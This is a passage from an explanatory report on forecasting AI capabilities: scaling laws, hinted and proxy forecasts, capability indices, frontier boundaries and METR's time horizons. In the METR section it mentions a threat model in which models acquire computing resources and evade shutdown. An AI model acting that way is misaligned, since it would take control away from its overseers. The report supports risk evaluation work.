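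The structure is close to Rasmussen's, but its inputs are much weaker. A reactor engineer can start a diesel generator a thousand times and count the failures, but nobody can count how often a criminal group succeeds with a model that is not yet on sale. SaferAI filled the branches with estimates from human experts, who revised their answers after seeing one another's reasoning, and from language models prompted to act as experts. The bridging model is therefore a judgement about what a score on security exercises implies for a crime. An exercise has a known solution and no defender to notice the intruder, so the score could overstate or understate the risk.

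Common causes are a more serious problem here than in a power station. One new ability, such as writing reliable attack software, might make every step of an attack easier and also attract more criminals. An analyst who treats the steps as unrelated could miss most of the increase. The errors in the estimates may be related too. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, unrelated errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If the experts all misjudge the model in a way that pushes every factor in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of sixteen. Language models standing in for experts are particularly likely to share their mistakes, since they were trained on much the same text.

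*Big Bang, Low Bar* offers the best defence of using trees to estimate AI risk despite the doubts about their numbers. A company deciding whether to release a model will rely on some view of the risk, and a tree at least shows where that view came from and which branch matters most. Rasmussen's trees were useful in this way even though his headline number was doubtful. Reactor engineers could also improve their inputs as the plants ran, because operators had to report failures. AI analysts have worse data on outcomes, since many victims of cyberattacks never report them and investigators often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

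## Forecasting a large model from small training runs

SaferAI had to fill its trees with expert opinion because nobody could count the crimes. The developer of a large model can get better evidence for part of the problem by training much smaller models in the same way, measuring them, and extrapolating to the large one before paying to train it. Researchers call a series of such runs, each bigger than the last, a *ladder*. They have used ladders to forecast loss very accurately, but have had much less consistent success with test scores, which are what most people want to know about.

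### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because the next word of a text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text.

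The published fit put E at 1.69. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the other constants: A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model the formula gives:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163
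- total loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 14%. This is not directly comparable with the 37% that OpenAI's figures imply for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI measured its loss on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, and the two companies split text into tokens differently.

The penalties shrink slowly. Halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. The formula also explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two models needed roughly the same amount of computation. Gopher's size penalty is 0.052, but its data penalty is 0.251, which brings its total predicted loss to 1.99. Hoffmann and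 colleagues found that Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula is unreliable at its extremes. As the amount of training text approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, but a model that has learned nothing and guesses at random has a finite loss. The formula also implies that a bigger model trained on the same text is always better, but a model far too large for its data can memorise the text and get worse on anything new.

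### Fitting the ladder

To use the formula, a developer works through four steps.

1. Train small models of several sizes on several amounts of text, with the recipe planned for the large one.
2. If the runs also varied other settings, keep only the run with the lowest loss at each combination of size and data, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does.
3. Search for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses, used a measure of error that limits the influence of odd runs, and started the search from many points in case it settled on a poor answer.
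4. Put the planned values of N and D into the fitted formula.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how a small error grows. Suppose the developer increases model size and data together, and the loss falls from 2.70 at 10^18 FLOP to 2.20 at 10^20 and 1.95 at 10^22. A floor of 1.70 fits these readings exactly, because the loss above the floor halves with each hundredfold increase in compute (1.00, 0.50, 0.25). The forecast for 10^24 FLOP is then 1.70 + 0.125, or about 1.83. If the third reading had been 1.97 instead, the best-fitting floor would have been 1.77 and the forecast 1.86. An error of 0.02 in one small run therefore changes the forecast by roughly twice as much.

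A forecast depends as much on how the small runs were trained as on the calculations made from them. Kaplan and colleagues, who published an earlier scaling law in 2020, advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of roughly three. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights and which developers normally lower on a schedule during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than the loss of a run designed to stop at that point. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Developers followed the 2020 advice and built models that were too big for their data.

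Even a sound ladder gives reliable forecasts over only a limited range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its forecasts got worse as the difference in compute grew. The paper proposes a rival formula, so there was a motive to look for weaknesses, but the finding agrees with the example above. Hoffmann and colleagues also got different answers from different methods. For Gopher's compute, their formula recommended a model of 40 billion parameters, while their overall analysis favoured 70 billion, about a quarter of Gopher's size.

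### GPT-4 and Delphi

OpenAI used smaller models to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to the smaller models' losses on code from its internal codebase, and the curve's prediction was accurate.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. It registered the forecast before training finished and used only information from before training began. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). The report shows the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result was very close to the extrapolated curve. The forecast spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting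 the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

OpenAI says it made this forecast before the outcome was known, but it published the two together, so outsiders can't verify the timing. The forecast also covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest because the method needs a reliable pass rate from several smaller models. These were also the problems most likely to show whether GPT-4 could do something new.

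For at least one task, extrapolating from smaller models' scores would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One entry, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on it, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4 reversed this decline.

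Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, made a more recent forecast with far more public material. It used Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which describes one of these models, reports the forecast that the team registered in advance for its largest run, a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. Marin needed another method to forecast test scores, because models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP scored near chance even while the probabilities they gave to correct answers steadily improved.

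### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, and a model gets partial credit on each one. If the model raises the probability of the correct token from 2% to 4%, its loss falls, even though it would still rarely produce that token. A benchmark usually marks the whole answer right or wrong, so the same improvement may leave the score unchanged.

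If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |

A model whose per-step success rate rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 seems to make no progress, but above that its score rises sharply. At 0.5, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts is about 90%. In the bottom rows of the table, a small error in the per-step estimate causes a larger error in the predicted score. A forecaster who expects 0.87 per step when the true rate is 0.90 will predict a score of about 25% instead of 35%.

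Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies this cause using five model families and twelve benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if it gives each of three wrong answers 20%, but not if it gives one of them 45%. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as the model grows, which a loss curve doesn't show.

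Wei and colleagues called sudden jumps in ability *emergent* in 2022, after finding tasks on which models below a certain size scored near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the scoring rule, as they do in the table, and can disappear under a rule that gives partial credit. Others think some jumps are real. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that certain abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found improvements that remained "stubbornly emergent", as quoted in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

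Both sides could be right about different tasks. But learning afterwards that a smooth quantity lay behind a jump does not help a forecaster much. To predict the jump, the forecaster has to identify that quantity beforehand, measure it in small models, and know how it translates into the score. This is easy in the ten-step example, but on a real task nobody knows how many steps there are or whether they are independent. Changing the scoring rule also does not remove the danger if the task is a cyberattack. An attacker who needs all ten steps gets no partial credit, so what matters is the probability of completing all ten, and that probability jumps.

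### Going through loss in two stages

Many researchers try to get from compute to a score by way of loss. They fit one curve from compute to loss, and another from loss to accuracy. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, using the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark rather than on general text. In a typical version, with C for compute and x for the loss,

x = E + k/C^g

accuracy = σ(h − m·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

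The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The forecaster fits E and the constants k, g, h and m to the ladder.

Forecasts are least reliable in the steep middle of the S, where a small error in loss produces a large error in accuracy. Suppose accuracy reaches 10% at a loss of 0.80 and 50% at 0.70. If the first curve forecasts a loss of 0.72 and the actual loss is 0.70, that 3% error will make the second curve forecast an accuracy of 39% instead of 50%.

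Lourie and colleagues examined how often the link between loss and accuracy is regular enough to use. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, only 18 (39%) showed a straight-line relationship between accuracy and a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

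The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection improved sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Results also differed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and another group had both used, and found that the two groups' trends clearly differed on three.

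The 39% comes from one collection of models and measures how well a line fits the data, not how far a forecast missed, so it is not a general success rate for scaling laws. Some irregular trends may reflect a narrow set of models rather than the task. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but the other group's results, which covered a wider range of losses, did. The study does show that a developer cannot assume a new task will have a usable trend and has to look for one, which is hardest for dangerous abilities that no small model has.

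### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues, who did their work at Apple, think researchers have been too pessimistic. They skip the loss and fit accuracy straight to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first subtract what guessing would achieve. If guessing scores 25% and a model scores 40%, its adjusted accuracy is (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%.

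Suppose a model's accuracy, Q, is 20% at 10^21 FLOP and 30% at 10^22. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 1.61 to 1.20. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it by a quarter again, to 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of 41%.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and used it to forecast the larger runs' results on twelve benchmarks. The errors averaged about 2 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's errors averaged 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the older two-stage method. The team attributes the difference to errors in the first stage that the second stage magnifies.

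These results conflict with Lourie's less than they seem to. Krajewski's team used well-known benchmarks and trained its models on a mixture that included code and mathematics. It also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, which removes much of the noise found in other studies. The largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, compared with a thousandfold gap in the GPT-4 forecast. The formula works well once small models have begun to succeed, but it can't be used when every small model scores zero.

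### Hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, Stanford, November 2026) offers a way round that obstacle by giving the model part of the solution to each problem, which makes the problem easier. A small model that never solves a problem alone may solve it when given half the working, and a slightly better model will do so more often. The hints therefore reveal differences between models that all score zero without them.

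The team varied the amount of help, H, in three ways. *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a correct solution. *Masking* shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. *Logit mixing* uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each step, it adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own scores, then picks a token using the combined scores. In all three, H = 0 leaves the original benchmark unchanged.

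The forecast then takes four steps.

1. Obtain a correct solution to every problem and remove the final answer, so that a model cannot simply copy it.
2. Test every small model at many hint levels, including zero.
3. Fit a single formula to all the scores.
4. Set the compute to that of the large model and H to zero, and read off the accuracy.

The joint formula is

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) · σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

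Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters when the compute is unpublished. F is the score at which weak models are stuck, u is the ceiling, l is the lower end of the S-curve, and the three b's set the curve's steepness and position. The formula adds the effects of hints and compute inside σ, so a given amount of help is always equivalent to the same increase in C.

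For example, with invented values of b₁ = 2, b₂ = 10, b₃ = −47, l = 0 and u = 1, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP solves about 0.1% of the problems without hints, which is almost impossible to measure. At a hint level of 0.6, it solves 27%. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would solve the same 27% without hints, because a hint level of 0.6 adds as much inside σ as a thousandfold increase in compute.

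The Stanford team tried this on Delphi, whose largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. With logit mixing, a formula fitted only to models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted that score to within 3 percentage points, using a thousandth of the compute. A standard S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after the researchers added models of up to 10^22 FLOP. The two-stage method, fitted to the small models alone, predicted a score of almost zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin had avoided this by fitting the second stage to stronger models from other developers, which a company building the world's most capable model cannot do.

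The researchers also tested families of finished models, mostly on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across the families and benchmarks, these averaged forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. The most extreme case was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The standard law, fitted to the two smallest models, predicted that the largest would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

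The choice of cases favoured hints. For their main results, the researchers left out any pair of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero without hints, because the forecast would be trivial. They also left out pairs in which every model scored above zero, where the standard law has nonzero scores to fit and would probably do better. That left Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma-3 on AIME, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Delphi on GSM8K. The method is meant for these cases, but a developer should not expect the improvement from 21 points to 4.3 on an ordinary benchmark.

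The forecasts were backtests, since the researchers could see the large models' scores while developing the method. They were also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. The researchers trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models from different random starting points and averaged the results. This reduced the logit-mixing forecasts' average error from 10.2 points to 3.3, across fits that used anywhere from a few of the models to nearly all of them. The best figures therefore depend on training each small model several times, which is feasible for a developer but takes planning.

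A hint is useful if a better model can do more with it. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried giving models the final answer some of the time, which does not meet this condition. If the procedure supplies the answer in 30% of cases, every model that scores zero unaided scores exactly 30%, so the scores contain no information about which model is closer to solving the problem. A useful hint also requires a correct written solution, which will be hard to get for problems that neither experts nor existing models can solve. The team has not yet tried hints on tests of dangerous abilities.

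### Using expert solutions as a proxy

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, also starts from worked solutions but does not require the model to solve anything. The researchers feed an expert's solution through the model and measure, at each token, how well the model predicted what the expert wrote. For example, they might check whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, or how uncertain the model was. They then average these measurements, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. Ten kinds of measurement and eight ways of weighting them give 80 proxies, all from a single pass through the text.

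The researchers used these proxies to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. They chose a combination of proxies using four of the benchmarks, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for every split. The rank correlation with the real scores averaged 0.81, where 1 means the order matches perfectly and 0 means there is no match. Ranking the same models by their loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36. No single proxy worked well on every benchmark, and the best rule that used just one averaged 0.54.

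Small models could also predict which training text would suit a larger one. The researchers compared 25 collections of text for a model with a billion parameters. Proxy measurements on models with 4 million to 90 million parameters ranked the collections as accurately as direct testing, with about 10,000 times less compute. In another experiment, the researchers extrapolated from early in a training run to a point with 18 times the compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

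A ranking is often all a developer needs when choosing between two recipes. It is much less useful for judging danger, because even the most capable of 18 models may be harmless. The "experts" in the ranking of the 18 models were three strong AI models, although the method also accepts human solutions. Ranking may also fail for very weak models. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam by their loss on correct solutions, the result was no better than chance. They used only plain loss, so the 80 proxies might do better, but nobody has shown that the proxies can separate models so close to zero.

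### Changes that break the forecast

All these methods assume that the large model will be a bigger version of the small ones, but in practice developers change several things between one model and the next.

*Training data.* Krajewski and colleagues trained a second ladder on C4, a collection of general web text. Scores on general questions still followed the formula, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, at compute levels where models in the first ladder had improved. A law fitted to one mixture of text therefore predicts poorly for a model trained on another, even with the same compute.

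*Post-training.* Most ladders consist of models that have only been pretrained, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change their scores. A testing rule based only on pretraining compute would not account for any resulting gain. Hinted laws forecast finished models fairly well, probably because each developer gave all the sizes in a family similar post-training. They would be less useful if the developer invented a new kind of post-training for the largest model alone.

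Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The usual estimate of 6 × N × D operations doesn't include it. A developer could build a separate ladder of reinforcement-learning runs, but a small model that never solves a task never gets a reward, so the smallest runs would again be uninformative. Several research groups have dealt with this in training by starting the model partway through a correct solution, much as truncation does in testing. Using such runs for forecasting is still only a suggestion in van Adrichem's paper.

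A model that can run code or search the web may make fewer mistakes at each step. If tools raise its success rate per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%. A forecast from models without tools would miss this improvement, and small models may use tools too poorly to reveal it.

*More computation at use.* Someone who can recognise a correct answer can have the model try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to include the number of attempts, and forecast HumanEval results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of attempts also changes how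 accurately such formulas extrapolate. Researchers running their own tests, as in both studies, can choose the number of attempts. To forecast what attackers could do with a released model, a developer would have to guess how many attempts they could make and whether they could tell when one had worked.

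## Forecasting a new model from the scores of earlier ones

A developer who builds a ladder of small training runs has to pay for them and use the same recipe throughout. Governments, outside evaluators and rival companies usually have neither the runs nor the recipe, but they have thousands of published scores for models that different developers trained in different ways. To forecast a new model's score, they reduce the published scores to one or a few measures of ability, extrapolate those measures to the new model, and convert the result back into a score.

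### One number for ability

Exam designers have long had to compare candidates who sat different papers. Their solution, item-response theory, gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and links them with the S-curve used for downstream scores:

success = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. The slope, a, sets how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

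The formula can predict a model's result on a task it has never attempted. Take invented numbers, with a = 1 throughout.

1. The model solves 73% of a set of tasks of difficulty 1. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, its ability is 2.
2. An older model with an ability of 0.5 has tried the new task and succeeds 18% of the time. Since ln(0.18/0.82) is about −1.5, the task's difficulty is 2.
3. The newer model should therefore solve the task 50% of the time.
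4. If ability rises by one point a year, next year's model will have an ability of 3 and should solve it 73% of the time.

The answer depends heavily on the slope. If a is 2 for the new task, the same 18% implies a difficulty of about 1.26, and next year's model should succeed 97% of the time. A forecaster cannot estimate the slope from one older model's result and needs results from at least two models of different ability.

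Step 4 also assumes that a point of ability means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Stretching the top of the scale would keep every model in the same order, but it would bend a straight line through past abilities into a curve and change the forecast. The objection is less serious for step 3, which stays within the range of abilities already measured.

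Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses the item-response formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats each benchmark as a single question with its own difficulty and slope, and fits all the models and benchmarks together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch used only software benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a prediction based on the overall index would have been wrong about which model was better at software.

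### Observational scaling laws and task demands

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed *observational scaling laws* in 2024, using about 100 public models rather than training a series of their own. They arranged the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component alone accounted for about 80% of the variation. Different families of models turn compute into ability at different rates, so they fitted a separate line for each family to relate compute to the components. An S-curve then relates the components to the score on a target task.

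*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found a similar pattern in a larger collection. Three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. This suggests that compute is more useful for forecasting general ability than for forecasting whatever the other two components measure.

Forecasters usually have to estimate a new task's difficulty from the results of older models that have tried it. ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the content of the questions instead. A language model applies written rubrics to score each question on 18 scales, such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. The researchers scored about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, used them to build an ability profile for each of 15 models, and trained a predictor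 to compare a model's profile with a question's scores. They reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a question correctly. The predictor's advantage over rival methods was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

The 88% should be compared with a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. ADeLe also needs a model's own results to draw its profile, so it can predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but not how an untrained model will perform. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to observational laws in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Forecasters need scores from a new model family before they can apply these laws to it, and a law fitted to one old family doesn't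 account for improvements in method introduced with the next.

### Six methods tested on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a new model's benchmark scores using only its release date or its training compute. With either input, they predicted the scores directly, through the first principal component, or through Elo ratings. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A model gains points when people prefer its answer, and more if its opponent is highly rated.

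Each of the four indirect methods has two stages:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is the capability number, and c, d, e and f are constants. The researchers fitted the straight line only to models at the frontier, and the S-curve to all of them.

They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

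| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date worked better than compute in both two-stage routes, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as larger budgets. The lowest error, 8.2 points, is much larger than the 2 points Krajewski and colleagues achieved with their own ladder, but a forecast with that error is still useful to someone who has no ladder.

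These errors also come from very short test periods, some only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about predictions a year ahead. Each period had only a handful of frontier models, and none of the six methods was a no-change rule, which is hard to beat over two months.

### The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale and colleagues then used the date-to-Elo route to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. This route had come second in the backtest, but Elo ratings were available for nearly every frontier model. For early 2026, the paper forecasts 55% with *low elicitation*, meaning a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and 85% with *high elicitation*, meaning the best published scaffold. Elsewhere the paper gives these forecasts as 54% and 87%. The gap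 reflected the difference that scaffolds made at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the researchers' scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

The best score rose from about 64% in April 2025 to about 75% by August, according to a comment by Aaron Staley on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about the best result going into 2026. The high forecast was 4 to 6 points too optimistic. A forecast of no change from April would have been about 17 points too low.

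The low forecast did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on SWE-bench's leaderboard for a minimal scaffold, which gives every model only a command line. That was 19 points above the forecast, though the comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to score about 30 points higher with elaborate scaffolds than with simple ones, but the actual gap was about 7. By then developers had trained their models to work as agents, so an elaborate scaffold added less. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low for a different reason. Nearly all their data came from models not trained to spend extra computation on reasoning before answering.

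Flaws found later in the benchmark make the 4 to 6 points hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score 84%, slightly less than the high forecast. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. Because the sizes of these opposing effects are unknown, a forecast could match the published score without being right about the models' programming ability.

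The paper also forecast scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench, the set of computer-security exercises, for January 2026. It forecast that models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years would be of little help to a company planning its safeguards.

### Forecasting the best attainable score

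For safety, the typical model matters less than the best one that somebody could build with a given budget. *Prescriptive Scaling*, from February 2026, forecasts that upper edge. The researchers combined about 5,000 models with existing scores and 2,400 that they tested themselves, and estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute fall below:

boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

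Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the curve, and a and β set its position and steepness. The method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the scores lie above it. A curve fitted in the ordinary way would run through the middle of the points.

The researchers fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models from the next period fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point shortfall is significant, because if only 96% of new models fall below the boundary, twice as many are above it as intended. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The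 test showed that the boundary lasts for some months, but it covered only amounts of compute that had already appeared in the earlier period, so it did not show whether the boundary extends to larger models.

Mathematics was the main exception. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the fitted boundary on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, was 54%. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better post-training had let small models catch up in mathematics, and no one could have predicted this from a boundary fitted to earlier models.

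### Time horizons

METR uses a scale that is easier to interpret than an index. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and takes the time they need as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is item-response theory again, with t for the human time, h for the horizon and b for the slope:

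success = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

In November 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These figures imply a slope of about 0.57, so the model should have about a 29% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

That percentage is an average over many eight-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human doesn't capture what makes one two-hour task easy for a model and another impossible.

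### METR's six-month upper bound

METR was assessing whether the models OpenAI might build over the following six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire computing resources and evade shutdown. It had no model to test, so it looked for a horizon that OpenAI was very unlikely to exceed.

1. *Resample the data.* METR used a bootstrap, which draws at random from the existing results, with replacement, many times over. Each draw gives a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 95% interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
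2. *Allow for unreleased models.* OpenAI might already have had a model this good for some time, so METR dated the measured horizon 60 days earlier.
3. *Extrapolate.* For each draw, METR continued the growth from that earlier date.
4. *Take a high value.* For each future date, it chose the horizon that 97.5% of the draws fell below.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This was cautious, since both observed growth rates give lower figures. Over the roughly seven months from 60 days before the measurement to mid-April, a horizon of 2.7 hours would grow to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, or to about 9 hours if it doubled every four months, as in the more recent data.

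METR added that most other extrapolation methods gave less than 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its final upper limit. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unlikely to pose either danger, partly because agents do worse at real work than on such tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing.

The forecast assumed no major breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities fitted the trend in training compute. METR had been making projections for only about eight months, so it had almost no record of its own to calibrate them against.

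### What the later measurements showed

METR published these horizons in the months that followed:

| Model | Developer | Published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 hours, after a correction |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | about 5.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |

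OpenAI's measured models stayed under the bound. The figure Smith reported for GPT-5.4 is less than half the bound, and even GPT-5.6 Sol was below it two months after the forecast date. But METR had meant to cover everything OpenAI had built by April, including unreleased models, and its published results cover only public models and omit GPT-5.5.

The forecast did not cover Anthropic's models. As a limit for the whole industry, 13 hours 25 minutes would have been wrong by May, when *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reported the result for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 shows how easily such comparisons can change. METR first announced a horizon of about 14.5 hours for it, above the bound. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours, below the bound.

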